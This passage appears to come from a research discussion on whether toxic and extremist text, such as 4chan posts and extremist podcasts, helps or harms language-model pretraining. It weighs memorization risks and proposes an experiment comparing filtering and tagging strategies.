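These results favour keeping some toxic text, but they don't show that every kind is useful. 4chan posts differ from C4 in style and subject as well as toxicity, so a comparison with harmless posts from a similar forum would help separate these effects. A model might also learn little from open abuse about an extremist podcast host who avoids slurs. Results from a model with about one billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

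Nikolaev and Mattheis warn that language models can memorize passages word for word, so even a small amount of extremist text could reappear in an answer without commentary. They also cite evidence that later safety training has limits. But they leave open whether developers should remove as much extremist speech as possible or keep it with an explanation of what it is.

Researchers could compare these options by training one model on each of four versions of the same collection of extremist podcasts, critical discussions and news reports: unfiltered, without the flagged sentences, without the flagged documents, and with tags. They could then test each model for toxic output, recognition of coded hate, and false alarms on people who quote hate to oppose it. Repeating the experiment with human labels would separate the effects of the filtering method from those of the classifier's mistakes.
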